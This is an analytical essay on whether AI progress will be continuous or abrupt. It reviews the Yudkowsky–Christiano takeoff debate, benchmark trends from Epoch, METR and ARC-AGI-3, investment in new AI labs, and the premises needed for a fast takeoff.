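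Researchers have argued about this since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted this improvement.

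*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that much of the sharpness came from the scoring. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a multi-digit sum is like the ten-step task above. With partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other a correct choice among several options.

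Their reply does not cover every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous scoring. The two sides were also partly answering different questions. Partial credit is the better guide for a researcher forecasting the next model, because it shows improvement before the strict score rises. But a customer who needs correct sums gets little from answers with one wrong digit, so for them the jump is real. The dispute is now more about which jumps forecasters could have predicted from finer measurements than about whether such jumps exist.

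### AlphaGo and EfficientZero

Yudkowsky has repeatedly cited AlphaGo as a jump that should have surprised Christiano. In September 2021 Christiano tried to work out how large the jump was, and his estimate grew as he worked. He first used handicap stones, the extra moves a weaker Go player gets at the start of a game. A chart from before AlphaGo showed programs gaining about one stone a year from 1980 onwards. He then switched to Elo, a system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Programs had been gaining roughly 200 Elo points a year.

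| System | Measure | Gain since 2012 | Gain expected from the trend | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published version of AlphaGo, about four years later | Stones | 4–5 | 4 | 0–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Stones | 12–13 | 5 | 7–8 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Elo | 3,200 | 1,000 | 11 |

Christiano made deductions for faster hardware and for the tendency of self-play to exaggerate Elo differences. He first estimated a lead of about six years, then seven to nine, and settled on about ten. That is right at AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity, so a small change in method can change whether Go counts as one. The first version of AlphaGo was roughly on schedule, and most of the lead came over the next two years as DeepMind improved it.

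Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked the stones as a measure in hindsight, and he thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was a huge leap. Christiano answered that the chart predated the event. He also thought the jump was so large mostly because effort had increased abruptly. Hardly anyone had invested in Go programs before, and DeepMind put far more engineering into AlphaGo than anyone had put into an earlier program.

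Yudkowsky and Christiano had a similar argument in November 2021 about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky said that if the result was real, it was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view. He compared it with DeepMind's MuZero, which had trained on 200 million frames, two thousand times as many, though he noted that MuZero had apparently reached a higher final score.

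Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, corrected the comparison. The 200 million figure was for a version of MuZero that replays old frames to learn more from them, and the original version needed 20 billion frames. Gwern guessed that the replaying version would need only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to reach the same level of play. Most of the apparent two-thousandfold gain came from comparing programs at different levels of skill.

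Christiano thought the true gain might be somewhat more than fourfold, but even that did not surprise him. He roughly guessed that the field had improved about fourfold, twofold and then fourfold in successive years. The previous record for learning from so few frames belonged to a program from a small academic group, not to MuZero. EfficientZero largely combined that program's way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of planning moves. Christiano said he would count it against his view if DeepMind had seriously attempted the same goal in 2020 and failed.

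Yudkowsky then pointed out that if Christiano discounts jumps on neglected benchmarks, he must also discount smooth progress on them. Transformative AI could also come from a neglected area, and Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening. He expected the work leading to transformative AI to attract far more effort than language models did in 2021. Language models have since become the most crowded area of AI research, so their recent progress is a better test of his view than progress on Atari.

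### An index, a time horizon and a set of games

Different measures of that progress give very different impressions of how smooth it has been. The smoothest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

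score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known results. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests together.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, shows the best score at 174 in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at 150 by definition, so the gain since that model's release in August 2025 is 24 points, or about 19 a year. The rate was about 16 a year up to September 2026, when Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. The size of the last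 step is uncertain, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in and older scores can move by a few points.

The index is smooth partly because it combines many benchmarks, so a model that suddenly becomes excellent at one kind of task moves only a few of them. How much improvement a point represents also depends on the statistical model behind the index. The forum post *General capability* argues this by analogy with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A different scale could turn a straight line into a curve, but it could not remove a gap between one model and the next.

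METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure with more natural units. METR records how long skilled people take on various tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to how often an AI system succeeds at each length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for the model, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

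On METR's kind of curve, the gap between these two figures means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer, which makes the horizon hard to measure. If the whole curve shifted without changing shape, a rise in success from 50% to 60% on tasks of a given length would double the 50% horizon. Because the test has few long tasks, a handful of lucky results could produce that rise. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and raised its estimate of the model's horizon to 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth.

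METR now says its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the model's score on an index of capabilities into a time horizon and got 87 hours, which would be about 2.9 doublings in the two months since Claude Opus 4.6. METR's tasks cannot confirm or refute this, so the measurements are least reliable in the range where a jump might appear.

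Progress looks most abrupt on the third measure, ARC-AGI-3. It is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules by playing. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score rose from 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026 to 30.2% in late July and 62.7% in early September. At 15 points a year, the Epoch index would have risen by about seven points in that time.

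The underlying skill may have improved steadily even though these scores jumped. In the S-shaped formula, a steady rise in capability adds a constant amount each month to the log odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). For the three scores, the log odds are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, a rise of roughly one unit a month in both intervals, which fits steady progress on a test with a steep curve. Three points from different models cannot prove this, and the first score is so close to zero that a few lucky moves could have changed it. But the scores show how a single benchmark can go from near zero to mostly solved in six months while a broad index stays near its trend.

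The testing setup can matter more than months of progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that managed its memory using features designed by OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that every stage of running a benchmark involves choices that can affect the result, which makes any two scores difficult to compare. A graph that mixed the two setups would show a large jump even though the model had not changed.

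### Whether new ideas change the slope

In the 2021 thread, one commenter suggested that a new idea changes the slope of progress rather than its level. The reply was that successive ideas may only sustain an existing exponential trend, as in chip-making. Engineers needed a long series of inventions to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but the doubling rate stayed nearly steady because each invention took over as an older one reached its limits.

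If the commenter is right, the graph of AI progress should change slope after a big idea, but not jump. If the reply is right, it should stay straight. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, provide a test.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. On three of the measures (the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

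The jump to o1 was small when measured in years of progress. In the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose from 132.3 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 to 142.3 for o1 in December. At the earlier pace of 8 points a year, it would have risen by only 4.5 points, so o1 was about eight months ahead of the old trend. That lead had grown to about fifteen months by November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0, whereas a jump with no change in pace would have left it at eight. The exact figures are imprecise, because the 95% interval for Gemini 1.5 Pro runs from 125 to 134, but they illustrate why Epoch AI found that two lines with different slopes fit the data best.

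On this evidence, the slope changed, as the commenter said, but the level changed too. The evidence also fits Christiano's view fairly well, since one of the most important ideas of the period, in the most crowded part of the field, at first put the index less than a year ahead of trend. The sustained speed-up that followed is harder to reconcile with the comparison to chip-making.

The fourth measure does fit that comparison. It uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. A single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions, but adds that only about a year of data predates reasoning models, which is too little for a reliable test. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics,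 where reasoning training seems to help most. They also cover many of the same models, so their results are not independent.

The trend before 2024 is another weak point. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose by 7 points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 a year later, then by less than one point between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The "old pace" of 8 points a year is an average of a big step and a plateau. The acceleration would look dramatic against the plateau alone, but milder if the baseline included the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

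Statistical tests for a bend also produce false alarms. Ho and colleagues dated the bend to April 2024 and found that the slope had risen 1.95-fold, just under the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, the same procedure reported one 38% of the time on average. The date also fits poorly with reasoning models as the cause, since OpenAI released its first one five months later. A fit that joins two lines at a bend cannot represent a jump, so a jump in late 2024 may have made the estimated date earlier. Other improvements from the first half of the year may also have contributed.

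Even a real change in slope may not last. Matheus Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, suggested that laboratories were scaling up expensive new methods from very low initial spending. Spending on a method can grow a hundredfold, from 0.1% of the training budget to 10%, without a large increase in total spending. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the budget, and progress would slow again.

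A temporary speed-up leaves a permanent gain. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, considers two years in which the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months before returning to its earlier pace of one doubling every seven months. Two years allow 6.9 doublings at the faster pace instead of 3.4, so horizons end up about ten times as long as they would have been. Viewed over twenty years, this would look like a jump equal to two years of progress at the slower pace.

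A second possible change of slope appeared in 2026. METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Globaia puts the rise at about 15 points a year before the change and 29 after it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

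Results from the models Anthropic had released mostly supported a jump. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above the same trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public results could reflect a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying pace. He argues that this explanation fails once METR's data on unreleased models are included, because the steeper climb continues in those data.

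The evidence for a steeper slope is still inconclusive. When METR added models from other companies, the increase fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold, according to Globaia. METR thinks the lower figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and had been catching up, but too low if the rivals' earlier models were more closely tuned to the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot redo the analysis.

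Results from more models should help to separate the two explanations. If progress returned to 15 points a year after a one-off jump, the index would be about seven points below a trend of 29 points a year after six months, and fourteen points below it after a year. Epoch AI's 95% interval for Gemini 3 Pro is roughly seven points wide. If Anthropic's index is about as precise, six months of new results might not be enough to tell the explanations apart, but a year of results should be.

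## How investment turns ideas into capability and economic effect

A new method can change the rate of progress only after someone has paid to develop it, so how much warning people get depends partly on when investment begins. In the 2021 thread, Christiano argued that a new method usually starts out worse than the existing one but improves faster. Eventually it reaches the crossover, when it overtakes the old method on a task people care about, and progress is then faster for at least a while. In a small field, nobody may pay attention until then, but in an important field, he thought, people usually start investing well before the crossover, at a significant fraction of what the old technology receives. His examples included solar power, digital computers, early automobiles and deep learning.

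If he is right, an outsider can plot two smooth curves and estimate when they will cross. Another commenter with a similar view guessed that this method would identify the technology that would lead to transformative AI at least three years in advance.

Christiano's account combines two regularities. Valuable things generally take a lot of work, and the larger the expected return, the more people are already doing that work. He considered the first a strong fact about technology and the second a slightly weaker one about society. He allowed an exception for a technology whose fixed cost is a significant percentage of GDP, if nobody can avoid that cost by building a worse version first.

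On this account, progress will be visible but could still be fast. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Christiano himself went on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026 to warn about how quickly AI might advance. One of Christiano's forecasts from 2021 has held up so far. He thought AI was reasonably likely to look fairly different within 20 years but unlikely to within five, and five years later the leading systems are still Transformers, though with reasoning training added.

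Yudkowsky agreed that most things take a lot of work, but he thought Christiano's conclusion followed only if transformative AI would cost something like $100 billion, several parties would invest $10 billion first, and that $10 billion would buy a large part of the benefit. He thought 20 or 200 people are sometimes enough, and that core research teams often don't work well with more than about 50.

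He also doubted that investors look far enough ahead. When they spoke in September 2021, markets were falling over the troubles of the Chinese property developer Evergrande, which he had been reading about for several weeks. If traders can be late in a market so easy to enter, he saw little reason to expect companies to invest in AI early. Christiano noted that the market had already fallen 2.5% in the two weeks before it fell another 1.5%. Even a delay of a few weeks would do little damage to Christiano's account, unless the new method also caught up within weeks.

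### Horses, automobiles and the Wright Flyer

A commenter objected that a new method's poor start strengthens the case for a fast takeoff. While the method is worse than existing ones, it gets little money, so many improvements remain untried. Once people switch their resources to it, progress can be very rapid.

Both sides cited the automobile as evidence. Christiano, who said he did not know the history well, thought that automobiles had replaced horses slowly, after many bad automobiles. The commenter replied that the bad ones had received little attention and hardly affected horses until automobiles became good enough and took over. Gwern Branwen, taking the position of an investor in "the horse economy", argued that breeders had made horses at least a quarter faster since the mid-1800s, but that anyone who forecast the future of transport or war from that trend would have been completely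 wrong.

The two readings are compatible because they concern people watching different things. Someone who followed automobiles could have seen them improve year by year, but a record of the fastest horses contained no sign of them. The difficulty is knowing which technology to follow, since AI has many candidates to replace the current approach and most will probably fail. The commenter therefore argued that a forecaster needs to know something about the new technology itself, and that anyone relying on base rates alone is in the same position as the horse investor. Christiano found it implausible that more than 30% of progress comes from unexpected methods that leap over the competition. The commenter agreed, but answered that a few such methods can matter more than all the rest.

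Yudkowsky said that the Wright Flyer, the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane, would support his argument as well as the atomic bomb did. Christiano replied that the Flyer had to improve a lot before it mattered, and that aviation became an industry while it improved. He thought this was closely related to why so few people had been working on aeroplanes.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, set out two explanations of the Wright brothers' success. Perhaps they discovered something important that others had missed. Or perhaps many people knew that a flying machine was possible but saw no money in it, and the Wrights cared about flying. If the first explanation is right, a small team might also find a key insight for transformative AI while everyone else is looking elsewhere. If the Wrights succeeded because nobody else was interested, their success is weak evidence about AI, since thousands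 of people now expect to get rich from it.

Bensinger accepted that the first artificial general intelligence will be poor compared with later versions. But he thought that Christiano's view also requires it to be unimpressive compared with earlier AI, and that this does not follow. The first aeroplane and the first nuclear bomb were both prototypes, but only the bomb could destroy a city, because the physics of flight and of nuclear reactions differ. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that if new discoveries in other fields rarely have an immediate impact, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it. Without a specific argument to the contrary, he expected that reason to apply to AI too. He started from a probability of about 5% that AI would be an exception, and he had seen nothing about AI that should change that estimate by much.

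### A model with two technologies

To illustrate the effect of late funding, suppose a new method starts at 1% of the old one's performance. If developers invest in it from the start, its performance relative to the old method grows fourfold a year. If they invest little at first, it grows only 1.5-fold a year until it reaches 10%. Developers then invest heavily, and it grows 15-fold a year because so many easy improvements are left.

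| Years from the start | New method relative to the old, funded | New method relative to the old, starved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 4% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 64% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 2.6 times | 5.1% |
| 5 | 10 times | 7.6% |
| 6 | 41 times | 24% |
| 7 | 164 times | 3.6 times |

A method that gains r-fold a year needs ln F ÷ ln r years to gain a factor of F. The funded method needs ln 100 ÷ ln 4 = 3.3 years to reach the crossover. The underfunded one needs 5.7 years to reach 10%, then gains 15-fold a year and covers the rest in ln 10 ÷ ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. A lack of money therefore delays the crossover by more than three years but halves the time from 10% to the crossover, from 20 months to 10.

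Extrapolation fails when an accurate forecast is most needed. When the underfunded method reaches 10%, extrapolating from its past progress still puts the crossover 5.7 years away. A forecaster could do better by tracking funding, because a sudden increase is the first sign that the old rate of progress no longer applies.

Task performance does not jump in either case. If the old method doubles its performance every year, the best available system also doubles every year until the crossover. Afterwards it improves eightfold a year in the funded case and 30-fold in the starved one. In the starved case, the best system is less than two years ahead of the old trend in year 7 and almost six years ahead in year 8. The new idea changes the slope, as the commenter in the 2021 thread expected, but the new slope is steep enough to look like a jump on a graph covering several decades.

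The result depends mostly on the level of performance at which money arrives and on the 15-fold annual rate. If money arrives at 3% of the old method's performance, the funded stretch lasts 15 months, and at 30% it lasts five. Christiano expects the money to come early in any important field, though early funding is harder to get if a method's gains appear only at large scale. Progress could be slower than 15-fold a year because developers can rent more chips within months but can't speed up a series of experiments in which each one depends on the last. At sixfold a year, the funded stretch would take 15 months even if the money arrived at 10%.

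### Lumpy discoveries and the size of the search

One commenter in the 2021 discussions proposed describing a field by how lumpy its available discoveries are and how much total effort goes into finding them. All else equal, more people should mean smoother progress, so AI would advance more continuously in a world of a trillion people. But even if investment in AI reached a meaningful fraction of world output, the discoveries could be lumpy enough to make progress discontinuous. The commenter expected practical details to make progress more continuous, because even a team with a unique insight has many small problems to solve.

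Another commenter asked why more effort should make progress smoother instead of just faster. The answer depends on how one measures smoothness. Suppose a field doubles its effort, and both large and small discoveries arrive twice as often. Each large discovery is now worth half as many years of ordinary progress, so the field has become smoother by AI Impacts' measure. But large discoveries still account for the same share of total progress, so by that measure the field is no smoother than before.

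The lumpiness of progress may also affect how much effort a field attracts. A field with many small, profitable improvements attracts more people than one with a few large, difficult discoveries, because ordinary researchers can contribute and companies can make money. If so, the large number of AI researchers today is evidence that current methods reward small improvements, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a very different method exists.

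Christiano's prediction also depends on how broadly one defines a field. In 1903 few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but flight as a whole, including balloons and airships, was somewhat crowded. The Wright brothers can therefore count as a small team in an empty field or as a surprise in a busy one. A commenter worried that people could explain away any jump in AI by narrowing the field in this way. If a small group reached transformative AI with some "Technology X", a defender of Christiano's view could say that few people had been working on Technology X, even though AI as a whole was crowded.

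The commenter thought startups posed the same problem, because small companies sometimes succeed where large ones with every incentive to succeed have failed. One reply was that you have to count all the startups, including those that fail. If they earn 10% on average while the rest of the economy earns 5%, the extra return may just be payment for the risk. An average of 100% would mean investors were missing something. The commenter accepted that most startups fail but said this was beside the point, because the actual path can be jumpy even when the expected one is smooth. For example, a lottery ticket has a steady expected value until the draw, when its owner wins a fortune or nothing.

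Another reply was that even the most successful startups are small compared with the world economy. By 2021 none had become worth a trillion dollars within ten years, while a project that rivalled everyone else's output would have to be worth tens of trillions. This is a good argument about economic history, but it has limited force here because the disagreement is about whether AI will follow that history.

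Christiano himself defined a field by its task. He would be surprised if a neglected technology suddenly overtook the best existing one at a task people care a lot about, even one as broad as making money. He said this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress. His definition makes the claim testable, provided that people choose the task in advance. It also weakens the argument from crowding, since a million people may work on a task with one method and leave another almost unexplored.

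### Companies funded for new approaches

Since 2024, investors have put billions of dollars into companies that expect much more capable AI to come from something other than a bigger language model. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) calls these companies "neolabs" and notes that veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started many of them. They are a partial test of Christiano's account, because he expects investors to put serious money into a new method while it is still worse than the old one.

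| Company | Founder | Approach | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI | Secret | About $7 billion | $32 billion |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | World models, which learn to predict the physical world | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion before the new money |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | Reinforcement learning with little or no human data | $1.1 billion | About $5 billion |

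Investors can fund an AI idea very early, as they did with Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In 2025 the company had about 20 employees and was raising about $2 billion, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever had told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb". When Nvidia invested in July 2026, SSI had existed for two years without a product or a public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026).

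Nvidia and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) did not disclose the size of Nvidia's investment in SSI. Webrazzi's *Nvidia, Ilya Sutskever'ın yapay zeka girişimi Safe Superintelligence'a 5 milyar dolar yatırım* (2026) reports $5 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that SSI has raised $7 billion in total. SSI had raised more than $3 billion before Nvidia's investment, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. If that figure and Globes' total are both right, Nvidia invested less than $4 billion.

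The other two companies also raised their money at the start. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* points out that AMI Labs had neither a product nor a research result of its own when investors valued it at $3.5 billion. According to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company was starting with fundamental research and, unlike a typical startup, could not release a product in three months. Ineffable Intelligence raised its $1.1 billion in April 2026, five months after it was incorporated. Kahn describes this as Europe's largest seed round (a company's first substantial investment).

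Christiano expected investors to notice new methods early, and recent funding supports him. Three companies with unproven approaches have raised about $9.1 billion in total, whereas AlexNet's developers worked with two graphics cards in a bedroom in 2012.

The sum is still small compared with spending on the established approach. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The three companies' total funding equals about 1.3% of the 2026 figure.

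Both figures in this comparison are rough. Much of the capital spending pays for serving customers, including many who don't use AI, and research is only part of the rest. The $9.1 billion leaves out other neolabs, such as World Labs, which raised $1 billion for world models, and new approaches inside the large companies, where several of the neolabs' founders developed their ideas. Even so, the new approaches seem to receive far less than the "significant fraction" in Christiano's account. He did not say how long before the crossover investment should reach that level, so the small share is evidence against his account only if one of these methods is about to overtake language models.

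Investment in new approaches could grow quickly, because they can use much of the equipment built for the old one. SSI had been using Google's chips and now gets access to Nvidia's newest computing platform, Vera Rubin. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. At the usual growth rate for notable models, about fourfold a year, a tenfold increase would take 20 months. Ineffable Intelligence will use the same Nvidia platform through Google Cloud, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). More compute does not necessarily mean better performance, but the starved case in the invented example requires this kind of rapid expansion.

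It is also unclear how new some of the approaches are. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, relies on reinforcement learning, which the large laboratories already use to train reasoning models. It differs in aiming for its models to learn mainly from experience in simulated environments instead of from human text. In City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel. If Ineffable Intelligence succeeds, people will disagree about whether it was a surprise from a neglected area or the next step in a crowded one. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reports that Jerry Tworek, who played a key role in building OpenAI's reasoning models, has left to start Core Automation. He too thinks models need to learn continuously.

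### Results and secrecy

Public results from these approaches are scarce, and those available fit the early part of Christiano's account. In December 2025, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined AMI Labs published VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that interprets images and answers in text. LeMagIT reports that it did about as well on visual tasks as the best 2-billion-parameter models and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, the steps that turn its internal representation into words. That is a useful efficiency gain at a very small scale. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 supported the theory behind the approach but showed that current models were still brittle.

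SSI published no research in its first two years. In August 2026 Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in SSI, wrote that he had just received access to the most important model release of the year. He did not name the model, but *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, links his post to an investor's earlier remark that SSI planned to release its first model that month. The article also relays an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. None of this shows how well the model performs.

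Secrecy allows early investment without the early warning that accompanies it in Christiano's account. Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI only after getting what the announcement called "rare access" to its research, so Nvidia may have seen a curve approaching the crossover. Everyone else saw only the investment, which is some evidence of progress but also reflects Sutskever's reputation. SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to about $30 billion the following year without any public result to explain it.

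The Manhattan Project was heavily funded and highly secret. Christiano estimated that it took a couple of per cent of US munitions spending, at a time when the US accounted for about 35% of the world total. He thought it was no coincidence that such a large spender built the bomb. As he would expect, the investment came before the weapon, but most of the world learned of the project only when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima.

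In 2021 Christiano thought that surprises from large private projects were quickly becoming rarer, but the neolabs are some evidence against this. AMI Labs originally planned to publish open-source code, but by September 2026 it too was keeping significant secrets about its progress, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article.

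### From capability to economic effect

Before a better system affects the economy, customers also have to spend money to buy it, connect it to their other software, check its work and reorganise jobs around it. Figures from 2026 suggest that customers are doing this much more slowly than the systems are improving.

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same question in a Census Bureau survey. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in a little under five years. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate instead, it will get there in a little under three. The survey figure doesn't measure how much firms use AI, since it counts a firm that uses it occasionally the same as one that depends on it.

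Large companies have expanded their use of AI faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. The effect may still have grown at companies that already reported one, and competition may have led companies to pass some of the benefit on to customers as lower prices.

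AI's effects are likely to appear faster in software, because AI is especially good at programming and developers can release programs without building factories. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). On a logarithmic scale, the increase in releases was about a quarter of the largest increase in coding activity, and the effect on users seems to have been much smaller.

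A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a 180% increase, and leaves all other work on a release unchanged. If coding takes up a fraction f of the work, releases increase by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ 2.8).

This equals 1.3 when f is about 36%. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build, testing it and fixing problems, limits the gain, so even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56%. The model is crude, since some of the extra activity may be code that nobody needed, but it explains how a large improvement in one skill can have a modest effect on output.

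The same bottlenecks could make the effect abrupt later. Yudkowsky considered a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations economically almost worthless, because in existing cities it still needs a driver for the remaining 1%. New cities could be built with fenced roads for such cars, but he did not expect anyone to get permission. Christiano thought covering every case mattered much less than the fact that the AI of 2021 was "still really dumb". If he is right, better models should produce steadily larger effects, whereas Yudkowsky's view implies that most of the value arrives when the last step that needs a human is automated.

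The formula for releases shows how large the difference can be. If AI makes every step it can do ten times as fast, output rises by about half when AI can do 36% of the work. Output is about five times as high at 90% and ten times as high at 100%. Going from 36% to 90% multiplies output by 3.6, and the last tenth of the work nearly doubles it again. AI could take over the steps at a steady pace and still have most of its economic effect near the end.

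## Whether jumps in ideas imply a fast takeoff

Ideas can arrive in jumps without making takeoff fast. Convolutional networks took three decades to win the ImageNet contest, for example. The argument from sudden ideas to a fast takeoff needs five premises:

1. Transformative AI needs at least one idea that nobody has found yet.
2. People cannot foresee the idea's arrival from trends.
3. A strong version follows the idea quickly and cheaply.
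4. This version outruns its rivals before they can invest in the same idea.
5. Its effects do not wait for ordinary commercial deployment.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. If existing methods are enough, current trends remain a fair guide to future progress. If people can see the idea coming, they will fund it early and prepare. If a strong version takes ten years to build, weaker versions will change the economy in the meantime. If rivals can catch up, no single project will gain a large lead, and several companies will sell intermediate versions. And if the effects depend on customers and regulators, the economy can change only as fast as they allow.

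Yudkowsky accepts all five premises. So does the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, who expects a small project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in essentially every field, in a world that is not ready for it. Other people reject different premises:

| Premise | Who rejects it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs a new idea | Researchers who expect language models to be enough | Existing methods keep improving |
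| Nobody can foresee it | Christiano | A new method starts out worse, so people can watch it catch up |
| A strong version follows quickly and cheaply | Christiano, AI Impacts | Weaker versions come first, and large jumps are rare |
| It outruns its rivals | Christiano | Investors put money into valuable methods early |
| Its effects do not wait for deployment | Economists who see AI as a normal technology | Every new use takes work and adoption |

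A person can find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each one has a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 17%. At 80% each, it is 33%. Multiplying is misleading if people forget that one fact could make several premises true together. Yudkowsky and Byrnes think one such fact is that general intelligence has a fairly simple core. If they are right, the core could be hard to predict, quick to develop once found, and far better than anything rivals have. Most of the dispute is about whether this core exists.

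### Whether AI needs a new idea

Byrnes estimates that over 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He believes language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He doesn't argue for this in the post, but he expects events to settle the question quite soon.

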